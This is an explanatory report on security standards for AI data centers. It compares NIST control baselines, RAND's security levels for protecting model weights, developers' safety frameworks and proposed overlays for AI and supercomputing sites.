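# AI Data Center Security and the Standards for Classified and Critical Systems

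## What the established standards are and what an AI data center contains

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings whose computers train and run artificial intelligence models. Its security covers the site, the machines and the people who work there, and is meant to stop outsiders and disloyal insiders from stealing, altering or shutting down what the site holds. The best-known target is the model weights. These are the numbers learned in training that give a model its abilities, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

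Governments have decades of written rules for protecting state secrets, power grids and nuclear plants, and businesses have standards for protecting customer data. Since 2024, researchers, companies and standards bodies have proposed frameworks for AI facilities, and the US government's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Still, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found a lack of established standards and best practices written for such sites. Specialists disagree about how far the older rules can fill that gap. Their disagreement depends on how those rules work and what the machines in an AI data center do.

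### How a security standard works

Most security standards are made up of controls, which are individual written requirements such as "two people must approve this action". NIST publishes a large catalog of them, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, and many other US rules draw on it. The catalog sorts controls into 20 families, from Access Control (AC) to Supply Chain Risk Management (SR). Nearly all of them are written without reference to a specific technology or industry, so the same control can apply to a payroll server, a weapons system or a supercomputer. NIST also updates the catalog over time. It issued Release 5.2.0 in August 2025, mainly to make software updates and patches safer (NIST, 2025).

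Control AC-4, "Information Flow Enforcement", for example, requires an organization to enforce approved rules about where information may travel, both inside a system and between connected systems. Other controls cover who may read the information. The organization supplies the rules by filling in a bracketed blank for "organization-defined information flow control policies". NIST calls this kind of open blank an assignment. Other controls contain a selection, which is a fixed list to choose from. The main text is followed by a discussion with examples and a series of numbered enhancements, which strengthen the control for systems that need more. AC-4(9), for instance, adds human review of chosen information flows.

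An agency protects a system with a baseline, a ready-made set of controls for systems of a given sensitivity, rather than the whole catalog. NIST publishes three baselines (low, moderate and high) in a companion volume, SP 800-53B. To pick one, the agency uses a federal standard, FIPS 199, to rate the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality (someone reads the information), integrity (someone alters it) and availability (nobody can use it). The highest of the three ratings determines the baseline, a rule NIST calls the high water mark. A system full of model weights might rate high for confidentiality and low for availability, and the one high rating would put it in the high baseline. That baseline has 370 controls and enhancements, according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, an unofficial listing. AC-4 is in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one.

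In setting the baselines, NIST explicitly assumed that systems have many users, connect to networks, serve general purposes and keep information for days or weeks. NIST also lists conditions that the baselines do not address, including insider threats, classified information and advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and well-funded intruders who stay in a network for a long time. An organization that faces any of these will probably need more controls from the catalog.

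NIST calls such adjustment tailoring. An organization can drop a control that does not fit its system, unless the law requires that control. It can also substitute an equivalent, fill in the blanks or add controls. It must write down its reasons, and a responsible official must approve them. It can also inherit controls from someone else, as a company that rents space in a data center might rely on the landlord's fences and guards. NIST warns that two organizations may both list AC-4 and mean different things by it, because each has filled in the blank differently. An organization that inherits a control therefore has to check the values filled in as well as the control's name.

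When many similar systems need the same adjustments, specialists can make them once and publish the result as an overlay. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) did this for high-performance computing (scientific supercomputers). They started from the moderate baseline and tailored 60 controls, aiming to keep the machines fast.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is also an overlay, still in draft, for AI developers. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit industry group. "SL5" is the highest of five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, and means protection against the most capable states. AC-4 sets a general duty to control the flow of information, and the draft fills in its blank with requirements that an inspector can check. All data from outside must wait in an isolated staging area. Only data that passes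 screening may move on to internal systems, and data that fails must stay in quarantine.

Filling in a control's blank matters as much as choosing the control. AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization", requires two authorized people to approve certain commands, and each organization decides which ones. It is in the catalog but not in the high baseline. Thiergart and colleagues add it for AI developers, with emphasis on operations that involve protected models or the cryptographic keys to them, but also leave the list of commands to the organization. A company could therefore comply by listing five commands or five hundred.

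An assessor then compares the system with the completed text of each control, including the values filled into its blanks, and checks whether the control is in place, works as intended and has the desired effect. For the AC-4 rule above, the assessor might read the written policy, inspect the configuration of the staging area and try to send a file around it. Assessors have traditionally marked each control as passed or failed. NIST suggests that they also look at groups of controls that serve one purpose, since a single failure may or may not weaken the protection as a whole.

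In the last step, a senior authorizing official in a federal agency reads the plan and the assessment, and either accepts the remaining risk or keeps the system out of service. For rooms and systems that hold secrets, the formal decision that they may handle protected information is usually called accreditation. It means that a responsible official has seen the evidence, judged the remaining risk acceptable and taken responsibility for it, not that nobody can break in. Under commercial standards, an outside auditor issues a certificate or a report instead, and customers decide how much weight to give it.

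### What each standard protects and whom it binds

The best-known standards differ in the attacker they have in mind and in their legal force.

| Standard | What it protects | Against whom | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General business** | | | |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Any organization's information | Threats that the organization identifies for itself | Nobody by itself; customers often ask for the certificate |
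| SOC 2 | Customer data at service companies | No fixed attacker; an auditor tests the company's controls | Nobody by itself; customers often ask for the report |
| **US federal** | | | |
| FIPS 199 and SP 800-53B | Unclassified federal systems | General threats; insiders and advanced attackers call for additions | Federal agencies and contractors that run systems for them |
| FedRAMP | Federal data in commercial clouds | As above | Cloud companies that serve federal agencies |
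| SP 800-171 | Sensitive unclassified data on contractors' own systems | General threats | Contractors, through their contracts |
| SP 800-172 | The same data in critical programs | Advanced persistent threats | Contractors whose agency adds it to the contract |
| **Classified** | | | |
| CNSSI 1253 | National security systems | Insiders and advanced state attackers | Agencies that own such systems, and their contractors |
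| Impact Level 6 (IL6) | Information up to Secret in the cloud | As above | Cloud companies that host it for the Defense Department |
| ICD 503 | Intelligence agencies' computer systems | Threats that each agency assesses, foreign spies included | US intelligence agencies |
| ICD 705 | Rooms and buildings for the most sensitive intelligence (SCIFs) | Intruders and eavesdroppers | Intelligence agencies, and contractors with such rooms |
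| **Critical systems** | | | |
| IEC 62443 | Industrial control systems | Four levels, from careless staff to well-resourced attackers | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator adopts it |
| NERC CIP | Computers that run the high-voltage grid | Anyone who could disrupt the grid | Grid owners and operators, under threat of fines |
| US nuclear cyber rule | Safety, security and emergency systems at reactors | An attacker whom the regulator describes in advance | Holders of nuclear power plant licenses |

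Most of these rules apply to a private AI company through its customers. For example, FedRAMP applies to a cloud service that the company sells to a federal agency. Training a model for its own use does not by itself bring the company under any of the federal or classified rules in the table.

Several of the US standards draw their controls from the same NIST catalog. The law behind the federal baselines exempts national security systems, but CNSSI 1253 covers those with controls from that catalog. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool for comparing sets of controls, IL6 starts with the high FedRAMP baseline and adds CNSSI 1253, an overlay for classified information, and a further set named FedRAMP+, in that order. Where two layers conflict, the later one takes precedence. Because such standards share the NIST catalog, a reader can compare them control by control and see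 what each one adds.

ICD 705 governs how to construct and accredit a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), including its walls. Thiergart and colleagues found no direct equivalent in SP 800-53 for its construction rules, and they put those rules in a separate chapter before the controls.

The standards also use different criteria for how much protection a system needs. The federal baselines require more controls when a compromise would cause more harm. The nuclear rule, IEC 62443 and RAND's scale for AI developers base their requirements on the attacker instead. The two methods can give a company different answers about whether it is secure enough, because the number of capable attackers a system faces does not always match its value.

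### Inside an AI data center

Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing environment of an AI data center into four zones: access, storage, computing and management. NIST originally developed this scheme for scientific supercomputers, which AI data centers resemble in many ways.

Everything from outside enters through the access zone. Users and administrators log in here, and machines called data transfer nodes bring in large data sets at high speed. Once a model is in service, an AI gateway here receives customers' requests, sends them to the right servers, and can filter and log both requests and answers. Guo and Tomlinson consider an AI data center's access zone more exposed than a scientific supercomputer's, because it handles many more outside parties and exchanges data with other organizations.

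The storage zone keeps most of the raw data (text, images, video and audio) in object storage, which is cheap and very large. Object storage keeps each item under a unique identifier and does little beyond saving and fetching it. Faster disks, databases and file systems hold the data that the machines need sooner.

Training takes place in the computing zone, on accelerators, which are chips for AI computation such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Software converts the raw data into tokens, small units that a model can process, and the accelerators process the tokens in batches. For each batch, the model makes predictions, and the software measures the errors and calculates gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the errors. The accelerators exchange their gradients, adjust the weights and start on the next batch. Training a large model repeats this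 cycle so many times that a run can last weeks or months.

Each accelerator needs data from the others before the work can continue, so the network between them must be very fast. One kind of link connects the accelerators within a rack, and another connects the racks. Together, these links form the accelerator fabric, which lets tens of thousands of chips work like a single machine. Some companies also train across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects distant data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cable.

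Administrators run all this from the management zone. Its software schedules jobs, configures machines, tracks identities and collects logs, and the security team usually watches for intruders from here. The zone also gives administrators control below the operating system. Each server has a small separate processor, the baseboard management controller, on its own network. Administrators can use it to restart the server, change its startup settings or replace its firmware, the built-in software that runs before anything else. These controllers, their firmware and their networks make up the management plane. An intruder there could bypass many of the operating system's protections.

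The weights move between zones over a model's life. During training, they sit with the gradients and batches of training data in high-bandwidth memory, which is packaged with the accelerator so that the chip can read it quickly. The weights of a large model rarely fit on one chip. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, while an accelerator's memory holds a few hundred gigabytes at most, so the software spreads the model over many chips. Newer number formats use one byte per weight, which halves both the memory the weights need and the amount of data a thief would have to copy.

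Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly. One broken machine can stop a run that has been going for weeks, so engineers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the training run from which they can restart. Each full checkpoint contains the model's weights at that moment, so by the end of a run the storage zone may hold many earlier versions of the model alongside the finished one.

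When the model goes into service, its weights return to accelerator memory, this time on the machines that answer requests. The chips read the weights repeatedly as they generate each token of an answer, so the weights stay loaded for as long as the service runs. Encryption can protect the weights on a disk or a cable, but the chips need them in readable form to compute, so Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection around the processor cores and the accelerator memory.

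The same paper proposes putting every system that handles protected weights into a weight enclave, an isolated part of the facility that runs only approved software. NIST's four zones group machines by what they do. The enclave would instead be defined by which machines may handle the weights, so it would include much of the computing zone and part of the storage zone.

NIST's zones cover only computing. Guo and Tomlinson leave the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. Older standards cover several of these subjects more fully. For instance, ICD 705 covers buildings, and IEC 62443 covers the kind of industrial controllers that run pumps and chillers.

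The operator of the data center, the owner of the model and the customers who use it may be three separate parties, and Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" among them. The customers want their data kept private, the model's owner wants its weights protected from the other parties, and the operator has to guard against harmful code from either of the others.

### The assets at stake

Most lists of assets to protect put model weights first, because a thief who copies them gets the finished model without paying to train it. Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These companies lose nothing if the weights are copied, but they still have reason to protect the training run.

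The second asset is the algorithms, which are the methods, code and research results behind a model. Thiergart and colleagues count as critical assets any research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable abilities. A thief who has the algorithms still needs computers and data, but can build later models as well as the current one. Algorithms are also far smaller than the weights, and an important method can fit in a few files or in an engineer's memory.

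Training data is costly to collect and clean, and some of it falls under privacy law, such as the European Union's data protection regulation or the US rules on patient records. Someone could steal the data or, without access to the finished model, plant harmful material in it before training begins.

That second danger is an attack on the integrity of the training run, the least tangible of the four assets. An attacker who alters the data, code or calculations may leave the developer with a model that has a hidden fault, without stealing anything. Ordinary defects can do similar damage. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong result without raising an alarm. Such chips can pass factory tests, so an odd result in a long run is not by itself evidence of sabotage.

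Thiergart and colleagues add a model's inputs and outputs to the list. An outsider with enough of a model's questions and answers can train a cheaper imitation of it without access to its weights, which is called distillation.

The weights and algorithms most need confidentiality, while a training run most needs integrity and availability. An attack on the power or cooling can halt a run just as a network intruder can. Under the high water mark rule, a developer that keeps all these assets on one system would have to protect the whole system to the level its most sensitive part requires. If the developer separates them, it can limit the strictest controls to the machines that hold the weights, provided it can keep the boundary between those machines and the rest intact.

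## RAND's five security levels and the older standards they draw on

How strict those controls need to be depends on who might try to steal the weights. Most people who write about AI data center security describe the attacker with a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report that Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and four colleagues wrote for RAND (2024). The report covers only the theft or imitation of a leading model's weights. It leaves out sabotage of a training run and theft of code or data, so a high RAND level does not mean that a developer has protected everything of value.

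### How RAND built the scale

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were government security specialists, people from the security industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The team used the interviews and published cases to list 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to reach the model weights. They range from cracking passwords to bribing employees, tampering with a supplier's equipment and seizing the site with troops. The team included a vector only if it had a documented real-world case, if most of the experts who commented on it agreed that it was new but likely, or if several experts described cases that never became public.

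The experts then estimated how likely a single operation using each vector was to succeed against an average technology company with ordinary security. They scored the likelihood for five classes of attacker, from 1 (at most a 20 percent chance) to 5 (more than 80 percent). Where they disagreed, RAND published a rough center of opinion rather than a calculated average.

The scores helped to determine how demanding each level should be. A defense against an attack belongs at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for the two weakest classes of attacker and 4 for the third, so defenses against it start at level 3. Placing a trained agent among a company's job applicants scores 1 for the three weakest classes, 3 for the fourth and 5 for the fifth, so those defenses start at level 4. Eight of the 38 vectors, including planted applicants, are out of reach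 for criminals but open to states, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

A score of 1 can still mean a 15 percent chance of success per operation, and at that rate the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is about 80 percent. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the total risk. The scores for states are also based on weaker evidence than the others. The experts agreed much less about them, and many of the national security experts said that most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

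### Five classes of attacker and five levels

RAND calls the classes of attacker operational capacity (OC) 1 to 5, and defines each security level (SL) by the class it should stop.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 can likely stop them |
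| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | SL2 can likely stop most of them |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have less money but real access | SL3 can likely stop them |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4 can likely stop most of them |
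| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them |

The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, the highest class, so a developer's need for SL5 depends on how badly such a state wants its model. A low-budget operation may still be very skilled, because a state can cheaply reuse tools it has already built for other operations.

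Each RAND security level is defined by a result, which is that attackers of a given class will probably fail. Its benchmark lists the measures a system would need, at a minimum, to achieve that result. RAND offers the benchmarks as guidance, not as a compliance standard. The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

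### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates, hardware login keys and encrypted storage. From SL3 on, the developer has to assume an attacker may already be inside.

At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, on machines used only for work at least as sensitive. Employees work with them through interfaces that make copying hard. They can use software that the security team has reviewed, run their own code on a server that releases very little data, or work freely on an isolated network in a room where no one may bring storage devices in or out. RAND suggests limits of 100 people for the restricted server, 50 for the isolated network and 20 for making copies of the weights. Some of the experts wanted to cut access to the low tens of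 people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The developer also screens its staff, has two people approve any change to sensitive code and pays an elite outside team to attack the system. It needs two independent security layers, each meant to hold even if the other fails completely.

At SL4, the developer stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The weights sit in a physically separate setup that connects to the outside only through simple, specialized devices, and the hardware limits how much data can leave. Where available, confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted and isolated from the host machine while the chips use them. The developer also bans phones and laptops nearby and guards against the simplest TEMPEST attacks, which pick up signals that leak from equipment. Even two people acting together cannot reach the machines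 without further approval. The security team grows to about 100 people and can veto product decisions, and the number of independent security layers rises to four.

At SL5, the weights stay either on a completely isolated network or inside a tamperproof device that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output its weights. At most 50 gigabytes may leave the isolated network each month. Armed guards protect the area, nobody works there alone, and data cannot be recovered if the developer loses the key that protects them. The number of security layers rises to eight. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that developers would probably need help from the national security community. The tamperproof device, for example, did not exist. RAND has since published a design for a data center that serves models, and Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft overlay for SL5.

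Older standards appear as individual items in these lists:

| Level | Older standards and programs cited | Measures for which RAND cites no standard |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | SP 800-171; Level 3 of CMMC, the Defense Department's certification scheme for contractors; federal guides on insider threats | Interfaces that let staff use the weights without copying them; blocking of queries meant to extract or imitate the model |
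| SL4 | FedRAMP High; Level 3 of SLSA, a standard for how software is built; the national insider threat policy; the reliability program for nuclear weapons personnel | A hardware limit on all outgoing data, set as a share of the weights' size; small random changes to the model's outputs |
| SL5 | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/SCI information, including the ICD 705 specifications; FIPS 140-3 for tamperproof hardware | A device that holds the weights and runs the model; running times that do not depend on the weights' values |

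RAND borrows security measures from these standards but not their enforcement. At SL4, a developer should match FedRAMP High but does not need the certification. At SL5, it should protect its model weights as the government protects its most sensitive intelligence, but does not need government accreditation. A company can therefore start adopting the measures on its own, but no official has to approve the result.

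None of these standards is enough on its own to reach the security level that cites it. For example, the NIST baseline behind FedRAMP High leaves out insiders and advanced persistent threats, so the other SL4 measures have to cover them. RAND also asks for "Security Level 6" under FIPS 140-3, which seems to be a mistake, since that federal standard for cryptographic hardware has only four levels.

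Most of the measures without an older source are meant to let strangers use a model's weights without letting them take a copy. A company that sells access to a model faces this problem, but an agency with secret documents does not, because it can keep them from everyone without a clearance. Some of these measures still resemble older technology. The SL5 device, for example, is similar to the hardware security modules that protect the master keys behind secure websites. But the newest parts of the benchmarks are also the least proven. RAND considers the defenses built around a model's inputs and outputs less reliable than most of its other measures. The experts also argued heatedly over limits on outgoing data, which some thought extremely useful and others thought both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

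### Protecting ideas as well as weights

Several of these measures work because a multi-terabyte file is slow to copy and hard to hide. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scale to the ideas behind a model, which size does not protect. They consulted 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to ideas.

The same idea can exist in code, in documents and in researchers' heads, so securing one copy does not protect the others. Many employees may also need the idea for their work. Workshop participants said that even the attention mechanism, a central part of the transformer design behind most language models, could leak through an overheard phone call, which a limit on outgoing data would not prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to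 defend.

Threats that matter little for model weights, such as a glance at someone's screen or a chat at a conference, become serious here. The experts rated several kinds of attack as feasible even for amateurs, including those using exposed passwords or former employees.

The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five classes of attacker and add measures to those that protect model weights. The main addition is compartmentalization, dividing up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorized people. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so that a planted employee can reach only one. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, remote work on the protected ideas ends, and the company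 may have to house researchers on site. These rules can hinder research, since researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

The experts disagreed about whether measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms are worth the cost. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were needed, while most with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states. The ideas these measures protect can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months.

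A company can choose different security levels for its weights and its ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of SL4 for weights and ISL2 for ideas. Protecting ideas more strongly than weights makes less sense, because weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

### Levels based on harm and levels based on the attacker

RAND defines its levels by the capability of the attacker each should withstand, while the federal baselines depend on the harm a breach could cause. RAND chose fixed levels because general frameworks increasingly let each organization define its own security needs, and organizations can disagree widely about how much security is enough. That may be reasonable when a company risks only its own money, but it is a problem when a theft could endanger the public.

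Standards defined security levels by the type of attacker long before RAND's report. IEC 62443, the standard for industrial control systems, has four security levels (SLs). SL 1 covers casual or accidental violations, and SL 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means and few resources. SL 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and specific knowledge of industrial systems. SL 4 covers attackers with the same means and knowledge but extensive resources and high motivation.

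Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products such as smart cards, is even closer to RAND's staffing and time estimates. Evaluators give each possible attack points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it would take. The total determines the attack's "attack potential", on a scale from basic to beyond high. A product resists a given attack potential if evaluators find no workable attack at or below it.

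RAND added a version for AI developers. Its scale covers a whole organization, including its staff and suppliers, whereas Common Criteria covers a product. It also estimates a budget for each class of attacker, up to a state operation with 1,000 people and a billion dollars.

IEC 62443 and RAND both abbreviate "security level" as "SL", which can cause confusion because the numbers on the two scales do not correspond. An IEC 62443 level applies to a product or to one part of an industrial system, and the owner can set different levels for different kinds of requirement, whereas a RAND level applies to everything that protects the weights. A data center may use both scales, and a cooling controller's certification to SL 3 under IEC 62443 is not evidence that the site meets RAND's SL3.

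RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they are meant to stop, but it does not specify which models need which level. To choose a level, a developer has to judge how much damage a stolen model could do and who would want to steal it. Federal agencies use FIPS 199 to rate harm, but AI developers have no equivalent that they all use.

### What developers have committed to

Leading developers publish their own policies, called safety frameworks, that link a model's dangerous abilities to the protections it should have. At least two of these frameworks use RAND's levels.

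Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. According to a newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company raised its security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND puts both groups in OC3, so the new standard is aimed at much the same attackers as SL3 but does not commit the company to the SL3 benchmark.

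A company that cites RAND may follow its security levels only in part. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework, which aligned its levels with RAND's goals but not with RAND's benchmarks. The company recommended level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but only as a step for the whole field.

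Anthropic has also made its higher security levels depend on the rest of the industry. Its original 2023 policy was based on if-then commitments: if a model passed a certain threshold of ability, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards, and it promised to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3, from February 2026, changed this. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some of these commitments, including a RAND security level, make sense only if its competitors match them, since it might otherwise fall behind.

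The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections for its own models and must now guard against insiders. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. For the whole industry, Anthropic recommends RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive. The July version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has a separate section of recommendations for the industry.

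Outsiders have little way to check which level a company has reached. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states flatly that no company met SL3 at the time, but RAND's scale has no certifier who could confirm this.

The commitments are often vague. Before the 2026 revisions, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The wording often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. That could become a legal problem in California, where a large developer faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

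## The case for extending general federal baselines

Because each developer writes its own safety framework, outsiders cannot easily compare one company's security with another's. A common standard would help, and the quickest way to get one may be to extend the rules that federal agencies already use. Supporters think NIST's catalog of controls and its baselines are sound, and that AI data centers need an overlay on them rather than a new regime. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, argued for this in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). NIST is taking a similar approach in its own publications.

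Much of the security work at an AI data center is ordinary. Whatever the chips compute, the operator has to screen staff, patch software, test backups and record who opens which files. The catalog's controls cover these tasks without modification.

Assessors also have years of experience testing the catalog's controls, and cloud companies that sell to federal agencies have already documented how they meet them. Under a new regime, assessors and suppliers would have to start again. Meanwhile, FAI warns, developers and operators either treat their sites as traditional data centers or improvise their own controls, so assessors have no consistent basis for judging the sites.

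The SP 800-53 catalog appears to cover much of what AI adds to security requirements, by one rough measure. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* compares the catalog with 243 AI controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. On average, the catalog covers 74.4 percent of each control's requirements. Coverage is full or substantial for 198 controls and weak for only two. These percentages are expert judgments, though, and 70 percent coverage of a control may still omit the part needed to prevent theft.

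### FAI's gap analysis

FAI looked for places where widely used standards no longer fit an AI training site. Its survey included SP 800-53, SP 800-171, ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls, and two voluntary NIST frameworks, one for cybersecurity and one for AI risk. All of them rest on assumptions about how a network is laid out, where security tools can act and what those tools can observe.

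The analysis covers only single-owner, single-tenant sites that train frontier models, the most capable ones. FAI left other sites for later work because each new type of hardware, ownership or use adds complications. This keeps the analysis manageable but leaves out some hard cases. For example, a company that serves a model has to keep the weights loaded while outside users send requests, and a company that rents its machines has to trust the machines' owner.

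FAI found six main gaps:

| Gap | The problem at a training site |
|---|---|
| Network traffic | Most data moves between machines inside the site, so checks at the perimeter and barriers between parts of the network are less useful |
| Management plane | An intruder who takes it over can spread through the whole cluster |
| Hardware, firmware and supply chain | Operators have to trust many more components, and the few companies that sell them have little need to meet a buyer's demands |
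| Checkpoints | A checkpoint is a recovery tool and also a portable copy of the model, and existing standards do too little to protect it |
| Detection and response | Monitoring tools may not keep up with the traffic, and stopping a run to contain an intruder wastes expensive computing time |
| Physical security and emanations | States may attack the building's power and cooling or pick up signals from its equipment, which standards outside the classified world rarely address adequately |

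According to FAI, the older standards work well in the settings they were written for, but they were not written for AI training.

An overlay can close some of these gaps more easily than others. Existing controls can protect checkpoints once someone lists them as critical assets. The accelerator fabric is harder to protect because it lacks points where a security tool could inspect or block traffic. An overlay can document that problem and require a substitute, but engineers would still have to build the missing mechanism.

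Until a dedicated standard exists, FAI recommends that operators start from NIST's high baseline and document where the accelerator fabric and management networks need compensating controls, which are substitutes for controls that cannot work as written. It also recommends that operators define weights, checkpoints and training runs as assets in their own right, and give checkpoint storage the strict access rules of a highly privileged system.

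The third recommendation is to treat the management plane as a "Tier-0" network, the most sensitive class. Operators would isolate it, monitor it where they can and vet the companies that supply its firmware. Lastly, FAI wants common names and response plans for incidents such as weight theft and checkpoint poisoning, with plans that allow for long recoveries and for intruders who have been inside for a long time.

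None of the four directly addresses signal leakage or the building itself, although FAI lists both among the gaps. A developer that followed all four would still need other guidance on walls, doors and shielding.

NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, after a workshop with more than 400 participants, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Related documents would cover incidents that involve training data, models and the infrastructure they run on. NIST may also revise its logging guidance so that investigators can trace what happened to a model over its life.

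### From supercomputers to AI data centers

NIST worked on security for scientific supercomputers before it turned to AI data centers. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (SP 800-223, 2024) explains that supercomputers vary so much in design and purpose that their owners found it hard to share security solutions. It introduced four zones, which NIST now also uses for AI data centers, so that specialists could write guidance for each zone instead of one rule for the whole machine.

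The overlay for supercomputers, SP 800-234, followed in May 2026. Guo and colleagues, who wrote it, came from NIST, NASA, several national laboratories, universities and the Defense Department's supercomputing program, so many of them also run supercomputers. Supporters of overlays can cite SP 800-234 as evidence that the method works for unusual computers.

The public draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), keeps all 287 controls in the moderate baseline and adds one, a limit on how many sessions a user may have open at once. It adds guidance or discussion to 60 of these 288 controls and leaves the other 228, almost four in five, as they were. It changes none of the controls on personnel, incident response or the supply chain. They may suit a supercomputer as they are, or the drafting group may have been mainly concerned with keeping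 the machines fast.

AC-4, the control on where information may travel, is one of the 60. The draft adds three main points to it:

- Connections between outside users and the supercomputer should pass through the access zone.
- The machines that control traffic inside the system should enforce its internal rules.
- Where inspection would slow a large flow of data, the operator can inspect a copy and let the original continue unimpeded.

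Checking a copy of the data while the original moves on makes sense for a laboratory that transfers huge scientific data sets. But if the data are stolen weights, the alarm may come after the original has left. The draft SL5 overlay instead uses AC-4 to hold incoming data until they pass screening, so a site that complies with one overlay may fail the other.

Encryption raises the same difficulty. Control SC-8(1) requires cryptographic protection for data in transit. Guo and colleagues keep this requirement for external connections but accept that encryption may not be feasible inside the machine, which may have to rely on a private network that outsiders cannot reach. They expect better hardware to make internal encryption practical eventually. Until then, an intruder on the private network could read its traffic, which in an AI data center may include weights and gradients.

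Other changes follow the same logic. Forcing users to log in again can interrupt a long job, so operators often remove the time limit and rely on measures such as screen locks. Scanning a huge file system for malicious code may be impractical, so data should be scanned on users' own computers before it arrives. A few changes instead make the rules more specific, such as saying that operators should clear one user's data from an accelerator before another user gets access to the device.

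The supercomputer overlay is therefore a useful model for an AI overlay, but copying it would be risky. It balances security against speed for machines that meet the moderate baseline, and a developer with more valuable secrets might choose a different balance. Guo and colleagues anticipate some of this, suggesting, for instance, that a supercomputer shared by several organizations may need a further overlay.

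They also recommend assessors familiar with supercomputers, because those assessors are more effective. This qualifies the argument that assessors already know the catalog. An assessor who has tested AC-4 on office networks for ten years may not know where to look for the same control in an accelerator fabric.

### What the draft for AI data centers adds

In July 2026, NIST published SP 800-239, the draft analysis of AI data centers from which this report took its earlier description of the zones. NIST's computer security specialists and its center for AI standards, CAISI, produced it together. Guo and Tomlinson started from the work on supercomputers and asked how machines built for AI differ.

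AI data centers differ in every zone. They pack accelerators more densely, use more kinds of them and calculate with lower-precision numbers. They also run a large, fast-changing collection of AI software and rely more on object storage. Some of these differences matter little for security by themselves, but they change what an assessor has to examine.

The draft then lists 14 threats and challenges. Several arise because an AI data center takes in many kinds of users and material. Customers' requests to a model are long and open-ended, so traditional rules about who may use which function are often inadequate. Developers also build on third-party models and data sets, any of which may contain something harmful. When a company trains one model across several sites, the links between the sites may expose internal networks to public infrastructure.

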